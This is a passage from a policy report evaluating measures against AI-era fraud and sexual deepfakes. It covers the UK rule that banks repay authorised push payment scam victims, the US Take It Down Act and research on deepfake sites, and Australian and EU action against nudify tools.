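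People also have to trust the check. In the Nigerian experiment, Byrne and colleagues tested a code that showed when a message really came from a digital trading platform, but the code did not make the business owners significantly more willing to respond to genuine messages.

A family password protects against only one kind of fraud, and perhaps a small one. According to DFN's *AI Voice Cloning*, a consumer guide that cites the FBI's figures for 2025, scams involving a relative in distress accounted for just over $5 million, less than 1% of recorded AI-related losses. Most of the rest came from investment scams, which often don't involve a supposed relative whose identity the victim could check.

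## The British rule that banks must repay fraud victims

When lessons and warnings fail to prevent a scam, victims in Britain can often get their money back. Since 7 October 2024, banks and other payment firms have had to repay eligible victims of authorised push payment fraud, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money from their own account. The victim might pay for a laptop that doesn't exist, or move savings to a "safe" account on the advice of a caller posing as the bank. Strong customer authentication does little against this kind of fraud.

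The rule regulates banks, as intermediaries, rather than AI. UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, says AI has created a "lower barrier for entry" for criminals, according to City AM's *Fraud losses surge as scammers use AI to manipulate victims* (2026). But the loss figures used to judge the rule include all such fraud, whether or not criminals used AI.

### What the rule requires

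The rule covers payments that individuals, very small businesses and small charities send to another UK account through Faster Payments, the system for near-instant bank transfers, or CHAPS, which handles large sums. It does not cover payments abroad, payments to crypto exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, or disputes with a genuine trader over poor goods.

Suppose someone loses £5,000 to a fake landlord:

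1. The victim tells their bank, which must notify the firm that received the money within two hours.
2. The bank decides whether the claim qualifies. It normally has five working days to pay, but it can pause the clock to investigate and take up to 35.
3. The bank must repay up to £85,000 per claim and may hold back an excess of up to £100. This victim gets at least £4,900.
4. The receiving firm, where the fraudster or an accomplice held the account, pays half of the refund. If the bank held back £100, each firm pays £2,450.

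The bank can refuse to repay a customer who was grossly negligent in ignoring a clear warning, reporting the scam late, not answering reasonable questions about the claim, or not letting the police know. It cannot refuse on these grounds if the customer was vulnerable in a way that made the scam much harder to resist.

Before the rule, many banks already repaid victims under a voluntary code from 2019. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) commissioned to assess its own rule, reports that firms that had signed the code repaid 68% of their customers' losses in 2023, while most others repaid 17%. Any effect of the rule therefore comes from replacing a voluntary scheme with a compulsory one, and might be larger in a country where banks repay almost nobody.

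### What the evaluation found

Frontier Economics collected data from 23 payment firms that handle 95% of Faster Payments, interviewed firms and consumer groups, and ran a survey. It compared fraud from April to December 2023 with fraud in the rule's first year, October 2024 to September 2025. It treated the months in between as a transition, because firms may have started preparing once the PSR published the final rule in December 2023.

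When the evaluators collected the data in December 2025, many victims of recent scams had not yet come forward. To compare like with like, they counted only scams that victims reported within six months of paying, which made up about 80% of the reported value in 2023. They then fitted a regression, which in words is:

fraud in a month = 2023 level + transition effect + effect after October 2024 + summer effect + random variation

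The model includes a summer term because losses peak every summer. The estimated effect after October 2024 was a fall of £6.1 million a month, or 21%, which is about £73 million a year. Moving the start of the transition by three months in either direction gives a fall of between £5.5 million and £7.0 million a month, so the result doesn't depend much on that choice. Losses also fell from £181 to £116 for every £1 million people sent.

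The share of losses that firms repaid rose from 54% to 65%. If £73 million is 21% of the earlier total, that total was about £350 million, which gives a rough picture of who bore the losses:

| | 2023 level | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Lost to scams | £350m | £277m |
| Repaid by firms | £189m (54%) | £180m (65%) |
| Borne by victims | £161m | £97m |

Firms' total repayments hardly changed, because they repaid a larger share of smaller losses. Victims were about £64 million better off. Frontier Economics estimates their gain at £73 million, mainly because it applies the higher repayment rate to the old level of fraud.

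The PSR (2026) reports a repayment rate of 88%, but this counts only claims that firms accepted as reimbursable. The 65% figure also includes losses outside the rule and claims that firms refused, so it better describes what victims overall can expect. But rates at individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because firms record claims differently.

Firms also spent an estimated £44 million to £56 million more a year on preventing fraud, handling claims and reporting data. Subtracting this from the £73 million fall in fraud leaves a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. This calculation excludes the extra repayments because they only shift losses from victims to firms.

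### Why the worst firms improved most

Before the rule, a firm whose customers received stolen money generally paid nothing towards the victim's loss. Now it pays half of the refund, so it loses money when criminals use its accounts to collect money from scams. Firms that had not signed the voluntary code also became liable for half of the refunds to their own customers. Signatories had usually paid those refunds in full, so the rule could reduce the amount they spend on them.

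In its technical report, Frontier Economics describes a firm that had not signed the code and feared its losses could rise to between £15 million and £20 million a year. After a review led by its chief executive, the firm added machine-learning models to detect fraud, began holding suspicious payments for investigation, monitored incoming money more closely and made its warnings clearer. Its losses were about half its forecast, though the forecast may have been too high. A large bank that had signed the code said it had already planned most of its changes for outgoing payments, but that the new liability for incoming money had strengthened the case for a system to detect criminals' accounts.

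Another bank added an indicator to its app that shows whether the bank is really calling the customer. The indicator and new detection rules contributed to a fall of more than 70% in reported scams by callers posing as the bank. That figure comes from the bank itself, and fraudsters may have switched to posing as someone else. The indicator should work just as well when the caller uses a cloned voice.

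The largest falls came at the firms where fraud had been most common:

| Change in fraud as a share of payments | Five firms with the highest rates in 2023 | Five firms with the lowest rates in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scam payments received | Falls of 52% to 94% | Between no fall and a fall of 23% |
| Scam payments sent | Falls of 43% to 88% | Between a fall of 36% and a rise of 64% |

Frontier Economics takes this pattern as evidence that the rule helped cause the fall, because the firms facing the largest potential bills had the most to gain from reducing fraud. That is reasonable, but firms with weak controls also had the most room to improve and might have caught up anyway. Some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually bad results to be followed by more ordinary ones. This is unlikely to explain all of it, because the worst firms had received 25 to 40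 times as much scam money as the best, relative to their total payments, and a few unlucky months would not produce so wide a gap.

### Did the rule cause the fall?

The rule applied to all firms at once, so there is no control group. Frontier Economics acknowledges that it could not isolate the rule's effect from other changes, and concludes that the rule drove the fall "at least partially". When the PSR announced the results, it attributed the fall in the number of scams to the policy without this qualification.

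Two other measures overlapped with the rule. Confirmation of Payee, which checks whether the name a customer enters matches the account, expanded to more firms in October 2023 and October 2024. It had already covered about 90% of transactions, so the expansion may have had little effect on total fraud. But the firms that joined later were smaller, and some may be among those where fraud fell most. From 30 October 2024, another law let banks hold payments they suspected were fraudulent for longer.

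Losses were falling before the rule began. Consumers lost £485 million to these scams in 2022 and £460 million in 2023. According to Plenitude Consulting's *Final APP scam performance data released by PSR*, losses in the first half of 2024 were 18% lower than a year earlier. Finextra's *APP fraud declines in H1; card not present cases up by 26%* (2024) also reported a marked fall in that period, based on UK Finance's data. Firms may have been preparing for the rule, but if fraud was declining for other reasons, comparing 2023 with the rule's first year overstates the rule's effect.

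The comparison could also understate the rule's effect. Frontier Economics argues that AI and the growth of online payments would probably have increased fraud, in which case the rule prevented more than £73 million of losses. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how much fraud there would have been without the rule.

If the £73 million and the cost estimates are accurate, the rule must have caused between 60% and 77% of the fall to cover its costs. That is hard to show without a control group. The cost estimates are uncertain too, because they come from 17 firms that found it hard to separate spending caused by the rule from spending they would have needed anyway. The calculation also leaves out the distress avoided when fewer people are scammed. There were an estimated 34,800 fewer scams a year, and 85% of victims in a survey reported long-term effects.

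### Fraud that moves outside the rule

A fraudster who finds British accounts harder to use can ask the victim to send the money abroad, where the rule doesn't apply. Consumers' losses from such international scams were fairly steady from 2020 to 2023, then rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused the whole £39 million increase, the shift to foreign accounts cancelled more than half of the measured fall in losses.

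Nobody knows how much of the increase in international scams came from displacement. Better detection may have stopped some international scams as well, and others might have grown without the rule. Frontier Economics recalculated the net benefit as if displacement caused the whole increase. It also added £18 million on the assumption that scams not yet reported had fallen as much as the others. At the low end, £17 million + £18 million − £39 million gives a loss of £4 million a year, and the high end is a gain of £8 million. Frontier Economics still thinks the true benefit is positive, because it expects that fraud would have grown without the rule.

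Losses to scams involving crypto exchanges grew even more, from about £59 million in 2023 to £153 million in 2025. They were already rising before the PSR finalised the rule and have dipped slightly since it took effect, so displacement is a less convincing explanation. Most of these losses also appear in the main fraud data, so subtracting the whole increase from the £73 million would count much of it twice.

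Fraudsters also changed tactics within the types of payment the rule covers. The number of scam payments fell from an average of 39,600 a month in 2023 to 34,700 in the rule's first year, but reached 44,600 in June 2025, above the 2023 peak. Much of the increase came from purchase scams involving small sums. Some firms said fraudsters were asking victims to split a large payment into several small ones to avoid detection.

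### Fewer scams but more claims

The evaluation found less fraud, but UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) showed more. Frontier Economics explains that the closest comparable total in the two sources, domestic consumer scams over Faster Payments, rose by 20% in UK Finance's data, from £384 million in 2024 to £461 million in 2025.

UK Finance dates a scam by when the bank closes the claim, while the evaluation dates it by when the victim paid. If a saver paid into a bogus investment fund in March 2024, discovered the fraud in September 2025 and got the bank's decision that autumn, UK Finance would count the loss in 2025 and the evaluation would assign it to March 2024, before the rule began. The evaluation's main estimate would exclude the case, however, because the victim took more than six months to report it.

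Investment scams can take 18 months on average to come to light, so many of the claims banks closed in 2025 concerned older payments. Professional Adviser's *Advisers need 'robust' scam protections as investment fraud losses hit £221m* (2026) reports that losses to investment scams rose by 40% in 2025, which implies an increase of about £63 million. UK Finance's total for all push payment fraud rose by £92 million, so investment scams seem to account for roughly two thirds of that increase.

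But late reports of investment scams cannot explain all of it. Excluding investment scams, UK Finance's figure for the second half of 2025 was still 21% higher than for the same period in 2023. The evaluators found a similar increase of 20% when they sorted their own data by claim date. Romance scams also take time to discover, and more victims may now be claiming. Fraud may also have begun rising again in late 2025, after the evaluation's data end.

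Newer figures make this last possibility harder to dismiss. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) puts push payment losses at £316 million for the first half of 2026, 22% more than a year earlier. A victim whose bank closed the claim in June 2026 after an 18-month delay paid in about December 2024, when the rule was already in force. Late reports of scams from before the rule therefore explain less of the increase as time passes.

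However, UK Finance's total includes businesses and payments abroad, which the rule mostly leaves out. The PSR counted about 58,400 reimbursable claims in the first quarter of 2026, 5% more than in the previous quarter but 6% fewer than in the third quarter of 2025. Firms repaid a record £72.6 million, but the PSR counts only payments made since the rule began, so its totals grow as slower claims arrive. The fall in the first year looks real, but there is little evidence yet that it has lasted.

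### Do repaid customers grow careless?

A common objection is that customers who expect a refund will take less care, which economists call moral hazard. If this effect were strong, the rule would increase the share of scams that succeed.

Most of the evidence is reassuring but weak. Firms have refused only about 3% of claims because the customer took too little care, which the PSR takes as a sign that people have not become much less cautious. However, a firm has to show gross negligence to refuse a claim for this reason, and some firms say the standard is so hard to apply that they never use it. There is also no earlier figure for comparison, because nobody recorded such refusals before the rule. More customers are making repeat claims, but that trend began before the rule and did not speed up afterwards.

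A stronger argument is that most people didn't know about the rule, and people are unlikely to take risks because of protection they have never heard of. In a PSR survey in January 2025, only 24% of consumers were aware of the rule. That could change as more people receive refunds. In the same survey, 53% of victims who had been repaid were confident of getting their money back if they were defrauded again, compared with 25% of people who had never been victims.

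Carelessness would probably appear first in small purchases. One payment firm told Frontier Economics that customers have no reason to check a stranger selling expensive trainers online if the bank will refund them. The number of purchase scams has risen by over 10% since the rule began. This doesn't show that buyers have become careless, since fraudsters also have good reason to prefer small payments, which banks find hard to tell from ordinary shopping. The optional £100 excess leaves customers with some of the risk, though it matters little to someone who loses thousands.

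A customer might also invent a scam to get a refund. Suspected cases rose from about 1,500 to 2,600 a quarter among 18 firms, but medium-sized and large firms outside the old code accounted for the whole increase. Firms rejected only 0.5% of claims by value as false. The true share of false claims may be higher, because they are hard to prove.

### Warnings at the moment of payment

The rule also relies on education, because customers who ignore a clear warning can lose their refund. In practice this threat seems weak. Most larger firms refused hardly any claims for lack of caution by the customer, though one firm refused 28% of claims by value. Among firms that did refuse claims on these grounds, the most common reason was that the customer had not supplied information, not that they had ignored a warning.

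The rule may contribute to education mainly by giving banks a financial reason to write warnings that work. Unlike the Danish bank's message, these warnings appear just before the customer sends the money.

*Preventing Payments Fraud in the FinTech Era* (Akesson, Gathergood and Quispe-Torreblanca, 2023) tested several designs in a randomised trial with 8,958 British adults. Each person used a simulated banking app to deal with three payment requests: an invoice for a new kitchen, a laptop for sale on Facebook and a tax bill. One was fraudulent, and participants had an incentive to make only the genuine payments.

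The researchers varied the warnings and the buttons. Some people saw extra messages about how much they could lose. Others got prominent buttons to cancel the payment, save it for later or call the bank. For some groups, the app showed warnings mainly on payments it rated as risky.

| Version of the app | Paid the fraudster | Genuine payments made |
|---|---|---|
| Standard warnings | 22% | 57% |
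| Standard warnings and extra buttons | 10% | 43% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments | No significant change | 65% |
| Warnings mainly on risky payments, and extra buttons | 4% | 50% |

The combination in the last row cut fraudulent payments by 18 percentage points, or about 81%. The messages about losing money cut them by only 18% in relative terms, and had no significant effect when the fraud came third, perhaps because people had stopped paying attention. The buttons still worked at that point, as only 1% of people who saw them along with warnings on risky payments paid, compared with 18% of those who saw the standard app.

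A button to postpone the payment seems to have helped more than additional information did. People may suspect a scam but feel committed once they have started to pay. The button gives them an easy way to stop and time to escape the fraudster's pressure. This fits the phishing trials, in which lessons seemed to work mainly as reminders.

The buttons also made people less likely to complete genuine payments, which matters more at a real bank because scams are much rarer there. A third of the requests in the experiment were fraudulent, but only about 90 in every million Faster Payments were scams in the rule's first year. In every million payments, a design that deterred 1% of genuine payers would interrupt about 10,000 honest payments to catch at most 90 scams. Banks therefore need to choose carefully which payments to question, and they still miss many scams. One large bank told Frontier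 Economics that it detected 53% of scam payments by value in 2025, whereas the simulated app flagged every fraudulent request.

Akesson and colleagues may overstate the harm to genuine payments, because they told participants beforehand that some requests might be fake. But they may also overstate the protection against fraud, because no fraudster was on the phone telling participants to ignore the screen. Staff at British banks described spending hours on calls with customers who still refused to believe they were being scammed. The study's funding came from a body financed by Britain's largest banks.

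### Rules that also bind telecoms firms and platforms

Banks object that they pay for fraud that starts elsewhere. According to the PSR, 69% of cases begin on online platforms, accounting for 30% of losses. Phone calls and texts account for another 12% of cases but 31% of losses. The repayment rule gives platforms and telecoms firms no financial reason to remove a fake advertisement or block a fraudulent call. UK Finance wants the communications regulator, Ofcom, to impose tougher duties on the largest platforms. Banks have an interest in sharing the cost, but the PSR also wants technology and telecoms firms to do much more.

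The PSR's *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026) schedules a consultation for December 2026 and a decision for May 2027. The proposals include collecting yearly data on the platforms fraudsters use, which would put public pressure on those companies without making them pay.

Singapore already makes telecoms firms liable for some losses. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since 16 December 2024, covers phishing in which a fraudster uses a fake website or message to steal login details and then takes money from the account. If the bank failed in a duty, such as sending real-time alerts about payments, it bears the loss. If the bank met its duties but the telecoms firm did not, for example because it failed to filter texts with known malicious links, the telecoms firm bears the loss. If both met their duties, the customer bears the loss.

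Singapore's framework binds more kinds of firm than the British rule but protects fewer victims. It doesn't cover payments that the victim knowingly approved, so the victim of the fake landlord would get nothing under it. A Singaporean bank can also avoid liability by completing a list of required precautions, while a British bank usually has to repay the victim whatever precautions it took, which gives it a reason to keep looking for better ones.

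Under Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which Parliament passed in February 2025, the government can designate industries that must take reasonable steps against scams, including digital platforms as well as banks and telecoms firms. Companies in a designated industry face large fines if they fail to take those steps, but the law doesn't guarantee victims a refund.

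## The Take It Down Act and sexual deepfake websites

Victims of sexual deepfakes usually want the picture removed and the person who posted it stopped. The US Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025, tries to do both. It made publishing such images a federal crime that day and gave platforms a year to set up a way for victims to get them removed.

### What the Act requires

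The U.S. *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) created one offence for real intimate images and another for "digital forgeries". A digital forgery is an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable viewer could not tell from a real one. If it shows an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it online without consent, and that publishing it was meant to cause harm or did so, including psychological harm. The image must also not be a matter of public concern or show something the person had chosen to expose in public or commercially. The maximum sentence is two years for images of adults and three for images of children, where prosecutors must prove an intent to humiliate, harass or abuse the child or to gratify someone sexually.

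Threatening to publish a forgery is also a crime, punishable by up to 18 months in prison if the forgery shows an adult and 30 months if it shows a child. This covers blackmail even when the victim knows the picture is fake.

The offence covers only forgeries that look real, so a crude fake that humiliates someone may fall outside it. It also applies only to people who publish an image or threaten to, which makes it narrower than South Korea's law.

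The removal duty has applied since 19 May 2026 and works as follows:

1. The victim, or someone acting for them, sends the platform a signed written request. It must give contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the victim believes in good faith that it is not consensual.
2. The platform must remove the image as soon as possible, and within 48 hours at most.
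3. It must also make reasonable efforts to find and remove any identical copies it knows of.
4. If it does not reasonably comply, the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, can take legal action.

The duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly carry material from users, as well as any that regularly publish intimate images without consent. Email and broadband providers are exempt. The 48-hour deadline starts with the request, not the upload, so a picture the victim discovers after three months may already have spread widely.

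### How synthetic control works

*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (February 2026) examines two events a week apart. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, which made it almost certain to become law. On 5 May MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sexual deepfake sites, closed after a service provider dropped it. The researchers treat the two events as one combined shock and examine posting on three other sites.

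To allow for other changes in traffic, they used synthetic control, a method that builds a stand-in for what would have happened without the shock:

1. Count the weekly posts in a site's sexual deepfake section.
2. Count the weekly posts in sections of the same site that the shock should not affect, such as other kinds of pornography.
3. Give each of those sections a weight, so that the weighted mix follows the deepfake section as closely as possible before the shock. No weight can be negative, and together they add up to 100%.
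4. Keep the weights fixed and calculate the same mix for the weeks after the shock.
5. Subtract the mix from the actual number of posts in the deepfake section. The difference is the estimated effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that one unaffected section has 1,000 posts a week and another has 3,000. A weighted average of 75% of the first and 25% of the second is 1,500, which matches the deepfake section before the shock. After the shock, the two sections have 1,200 and 3,200 posts, so the weighted average is 1,700. If the deepfake section now has 2,400 posts, the estimated effect is an increase of 700 posts a week.

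The researchers ran placebo tests to see whether chance could explain a gap. They repeated the calculation for each unaffected section as if the shock had hit it, and compared how much each section differed from its mix after the shock with how much it had differed before. If the deepfake section ranks first among the 27 sections on this comparison, the p-value is 1/27, or about 0.037, because a section picked at random would rank first about 4% of the time.

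### Posting did not fall

The data cover November 2024 to the end of September 2025, including 23 weeks after the House vote. Site A is a large forum with a section for deepfakes of well-known adults. Site B is an image site where users tag their own uploads. Site C is an anonymous message board with a section for sexual requests. In a sample of 1,000 opening posts there, 86.1% were requests for a sexual deepfake. Most targets were private people, whom the posters often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

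| Section | What the researchers counted each week | Average gap after the shock | Rank in placebo test | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Site B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 | 0.018 |
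| Site B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Site B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| Site C, requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

The extra posts equal about half of the average weekly volume in the deepfake section on site A, a third in the request section on site C, and a ninth in the "AI-generated" section on site B. No section had a statistically significant fall in posts, so there is no sign that the vote and the closure together suppressed sexual deepfakes on these sites.

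The evidence that they caused an increase is weaker. On site C the researchers had only nine other sections for comparison, so the request section would rank first by chance one time in ten. They count the result as significant because its p-value is the lowest the test could produce, which is a lenient standard. The site had also been offline for 11 days until just before the vote, so its normal level is harder to judge.

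On site B, the section that grew covers anything made with AI, possibly including pictures of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" section, for images altered to look like someone else, fits the definition of sexual deepfakes more closely, and it did not measurably change. Users may also have changed how they tag their uploads.

Site A has the clearest measure, but posts there began increasing in mid-March, about six weeks before the vote. When the researchers moved the start date to 16 March, a deadline for websites under Britain's Online Safety Act, the average gap was slightly larger, at 763 posts a week. They suggest that users may have anticipated the American law or reacted to the British one. Better image generators could also explain the increase. They would increase posts in a deepfake section but not in most other sections, and synthetic control cannot remove the effect of something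 that affects only the section under study.

### Did users move, or did the activity grow?

The researchers conclude that the shock mainly moved activity between platforms, though they also report growth overall. Judging by their figures, people leaving MrDeepfakes cannot explain all of the new activity. Site A gained about 2,560 more newly active contributors than expected over the 23 weeks (111 a week), which is more than the 1,880 contributors MrDeepfakes had in its whole existence. The comparison is rough, because "newly active" means that someone had not posted for two months, so one person could be counted twice, and people who had only watched on MrDeepfakes might have started posting elsewhere.

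The study did not follow users from site to site or measure how much weekly posting ended when MrDeepfakes closed, so its data do not show how much of the increase was displacement or whether the total across all sites rose. But displacement has happened before. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned a deepfake forum. In 2018, two large sites for sex advertisements closed after Congress passed two bills against online sex trafficking. Within months, advertisements and visits had increased on sites abroad.

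The study also cannot separate the effect of the vote from that of the closure. The closure might have sent users to site A while the new law deterred others, and the estimate would show only the net effect. The study's data end more than seven months before the removal duty began, and before anyone had been convicted under the Act. The results are therefore evidence about a new criminal law with little visible enforcement and one site closure, not about the duty to remove images within 48 hours.

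Still, the three sites give some idea of where a removal duty is likely to fail. Site A had no removal procedure and appeared to run on infrastructure linked to Belize. Site B seemed to honour at least some removal requests. Site C explained how to request removal, but posts there disappear within days, often before anyone could process a request.

### Forms, warnings and arrests

Mainstream platforms have mostly set up the required forms. Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, checked 16 apps and platforms three times between 12 and 19 May 2026. By the deadline it had found some way to report sexual deepfakes on all of them except Apple's App Store. Some of the reporting options were awkward to use. Bluesky put its option under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account, which a victim may not have. Indicator did not test whether platforms acted on the reports, but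 it cited a 2024 test in which X failed to remove the deepfake nudes that researchers had flagged.

There seem to be no published figures on how many images platforms have removed under the Act. The law does not require platforms to publish them, though on the day the removal duty began, Techdirt's *Hey Platforms* urged companies to include them in their transparency reports. Without them, outsiders cannot tell how often platforms meet the deadline or remove lawful material.

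The FTC (2026) now takes online complaints about platforms that ignore removal requests or provide no way to make them. It also sent warning letters to 12 companies that had nudify tools and appeared to offer victims no way to request removal. In the letters, the FTC warned of penalties of up to $53,088 per violation, but according to its template, the letters are not formal findings that anyone broke the law. A nudify company could comply by adding a form and honouring requests while still producing new images. Bans on the tools address this problem more directly. As of early December 2026, the FTC does not appear to have sued or fined any company under the Act.

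In June 2026 US authorities seized two domain names that had been used to publish hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had alerted the Americans to the site, and a parallel French investigation led to an arrest in Nice. One warrant took down material that would have required a vast number of separate removal requests. But seizing a domain name doesn't delete the files, and earlier closures suggest that some users will have gone elsewhere.

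*First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that the first person convicted under the Act, an Ohio man, was sentenced to 15 years in prison in September 2026. He had also pleaded guilty to cyberstalking and to producing obscene images of child sexual abuse, so most of the sentence presumably reflects those crimes. He had installed more than 24 AI platforms on his phone, according to *Progress! Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act Gathers Momentum* by NCOSE, a campaign group that supported the law, so closing any one of them would hardly have hindered him.

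In May 2026 prosecutors charged two more men. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Individuals Arrested for Publishing AI Deepfake Pornography* alleges that one had published at least 360 albums showing about 90 women since the Act took effect, with millions of views. The other allegedly published about 113 albums showing about 50 women, some of them not public figures, with nearly a million views. Neither has been convicted. If the charges are true, the new criminal ban failed to deter these men during its first year. But their cases are weak evidence about deterrence in general, because anyone who stopped posting because of the Act would not appear in a court case.

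### False requests and over-removal

Critics of the Act fear that platforms will remove too much content. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford University, told Indicator that the short deadline, the large fines and the protection for mistaken removals create a "shoot first, ask questions never" dynamic. She worries that people will use false requests against trans people, sex workers who consented to their pictures, or political speech. Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself.

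Suppose a moderator thinks a removal request has only a 5% chance of being valid. If every wrongful refusal led to the maximum penalty, refusing would cost the platform an average of about $2,650 (5% of $53,088). Removing the picture would carry no legal liability, because the Act protects platforms that remove apparently unlawful material in good faith, even if it turns out to be lawful. The real risk of a fine is much lower, since the FTC cannot pursue every refusal, but a cautious platform still has a reason to remove the picture.

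The Act's wording gives critics further grounds for concern. A removal request needs a signature and a statement of good faith, but not proof of identity. The Act sets no penalty for a false request and gives the person who posted the picture no way to appeal. The criminal offence has an exception for matters of public concern, but the removal duty does not.

Defenders of the law have reasonable answers to some of these criticisms. The duty covers only intimate images, so a politician cannot validly use it against an ordinary satirical video. The law requires platforms to comply reasonably, not perfectly, which leaves them some room to reject obvious abuse. Wrongly leaving up a sexual deepfake also does more harm than wrongly removing a picture, because a platform can restore the picture, but nobody can reliably recall a deepfake once people have copied it. This is a good argument for a short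 deadline but a weaker one against an appeal, which would do victims little harm if the picture stayed down during the appeal.

Pfefferkorn also expects enforcement to be politically biased, with few consequences for platforms close to the administration, particularly X. There are no published removal figures and no FTC cases against platforms, so there is not yet enough evidence to judge either fear.

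The Act's constitutionality is also unsettled. Section 230, which blocked California's rule for platforms, is less of an obstacle to the Act because Congress can make exceptions to its own statutes. But the First Amendment limits Congress too, and according to the Techdirt article, the duty to remove copies may not be constitutional.

### Encrypted messages

The Act counts messages as user content, and it exempts email but not private messaging. The FTC's guidance includes messaging services among those the law may cover, according to Digital Watch's *FTC guidance sets out platform duties under Take It Down Act*. But with end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipients can read a message, so the company cannot look for a reported picture or its copies. The objection to covering encrypted services is that a company might weaken its encryption, or scan pictures on people's phones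 before they are sent, to avoid a fine.

The Act's wording may limit the risk to encryption. The duty applies to images "published" on a platform, and a company could argue that a private message is not published. The company also has to make only reasonable efforts to remove identical copies, and only "known" ones. If courts accept this reading, the Act would not threaten encryption, but it would miss much of the abuse. Indicator points out that many sexual deepfakes circulate in private groups through disappearing messages that victims cannot see. These victims would also struggle to tell the platform where to find the images.

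### What victims can do, if they know

The Act gives victims a legal claim to have a picture removed, which AI literacy education cannot do. Victims can make this claim without knowing who posted the picture, and whether or not viewers believe it is real.

Under the Act, a victim must ask each platform that carries the picture to remove it. The platform must then look only for identical copies, so someone who crops the image may force the victim to start again. Meta uses hashing, which gives each picture a digital fingerprint, to find copies and block new uploads, but the Act does not require every platform to do the same.

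The Act also does not let victims sue the person who posted the picture. An earlier federal law allows such lawsuits over real intimate images, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act*, it is unsettled whether that law covers digitally altered ones. NCOSE is campaigning for a separate bill, the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims of sexual deepfakes sue.

People also need to know they have rights of this kind, because the 48 hours start only when someone makes a request. The right form can be hard to find. Indicator cites a review by Cornell Tech student Rachel Keels, which found that advertisements for paid services can push the free forms down in search results. Some of those services do not specialise in sexual deepfakes.

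Paying for help can be risky. In October 2026 the FTC (2026) sued a company, accusing it of misleading victims of sexual blackmail into believing it would identify the criminals and end the attacks. A removal request might not have helped those victims, since a blackmailer may not have published anything yet. But the victims could have reported the threat to the police for free, and threatening to publish can itself be a crime under the Act.

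Government agencies have started to publicise the law. The FTC's advice, reprinted for Kansas readers in the Hays Post's *FTC* (2026), explains that platforms must provide a way to report intimate images, including deepfakes. The FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) explains how to complain to the agency if the platform has not acted after 48 hours. Kiser's *Rising A.I. Scams* (2026) reports that Wisconsin's consumer protection agency combined information about the Act with a warning about scammers who use AI to alter images.

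This is a different kind of AI literacy from spotting fakes. It could also help enforcement, because the FTC relies partly on complaints to learn which platforms ignore removal requests. No known study has measured whether such advice leads more victims to request removal or gets their pictures taken down sooner.

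## Blocking and banning nudify tools in Australia and the European Union

The Take It Down Act's removal duty helps only after someone has made and posted a sexual deepfake. Australia and the European Union have acted against the nudify tools themselves, and their measures are the clearest examples of regulating the technology directly. Since 2025, Australia has pressed individual services to block Australians or check their ages. The EU ban covers the whole market, but it began to apply only on 2 December 2026.

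### Australia's case-by-case approach

eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, began without a law against nudify tools and relied on rules with a wider purpose. In September 2025 it sent a formal warning to a British company whose websites Australian pupils had used to make sexual deepfakes of classmates. The legal basis was an industry standard under the Online Safety Act that requires online services to take meaningful steps against child sexual abuse material. According to eSafety, the company had advertised the undressing of "any girl" and offered a "schoolgirl" option. By November it had blocked Australian users.

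A second set of rules, the Age-Restricted Material Codes, took effect in March 2026. Under these codes, an AI service that can produce sexually explicit material must keep out users under 18. Enforcement goes in steps:

1. eSafety contacts the provider and asks for safeguards.
2. If the provider does not cooperate, eSafety issues a direction to comply. In the first case it allowed 14 days.
3. If the provider misses the deadline, eSafety can seek a civil penalty of up to A$49.5 million and issue notices for search engines to stop listing the service.

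eSafety (2026) reported in May that it had issued its first direction under the codes to a company in Argentina that had not answered its earlier approach. By late June the company had blocked Australians from its service and two associated ones. A formal threat can evidently get a foreign company to act after it has ignored a request, though it is unclear whether the possible fine or the loss of search traffic mattered more.

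In eSafety's *Another three ‘nudifying’ services go dark in Australia as regulatory pressure mounts*, which MLex's *Three 'nudifying' AI services forced to withdraw from Australia, watchdog says* (2026) dates to 26 June, the regulator announced that the seven most-used services in Australia had either withdrawn or taken measures to comply. Their situations differed a good deal:

| Services | Australian visits before action | eSafety's action | Position in late June 2026 |
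|---|---|---|---|
| Three from the British company | About 100,000 a month | Formal warning, September 2025 | Back under a new owner, with age checks |
| The Argentine service and two associated ones | 40,000 to 50,000 a month for the main service | Direction to comply, May 2026 | Closed to Australians until they add age checks |
| One other | Not published | Direction to comply, June 2026 | Had promised to comply within three weeks |

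So only three of the seven were closed to Australian adults at that point. Age checks keep children from using a tool, but they do little to protect the person in the photograph from adult users. A man who wants a fake nude of a colleague can prove his age and continue, although the check may deter some people who want to stay anonymous.

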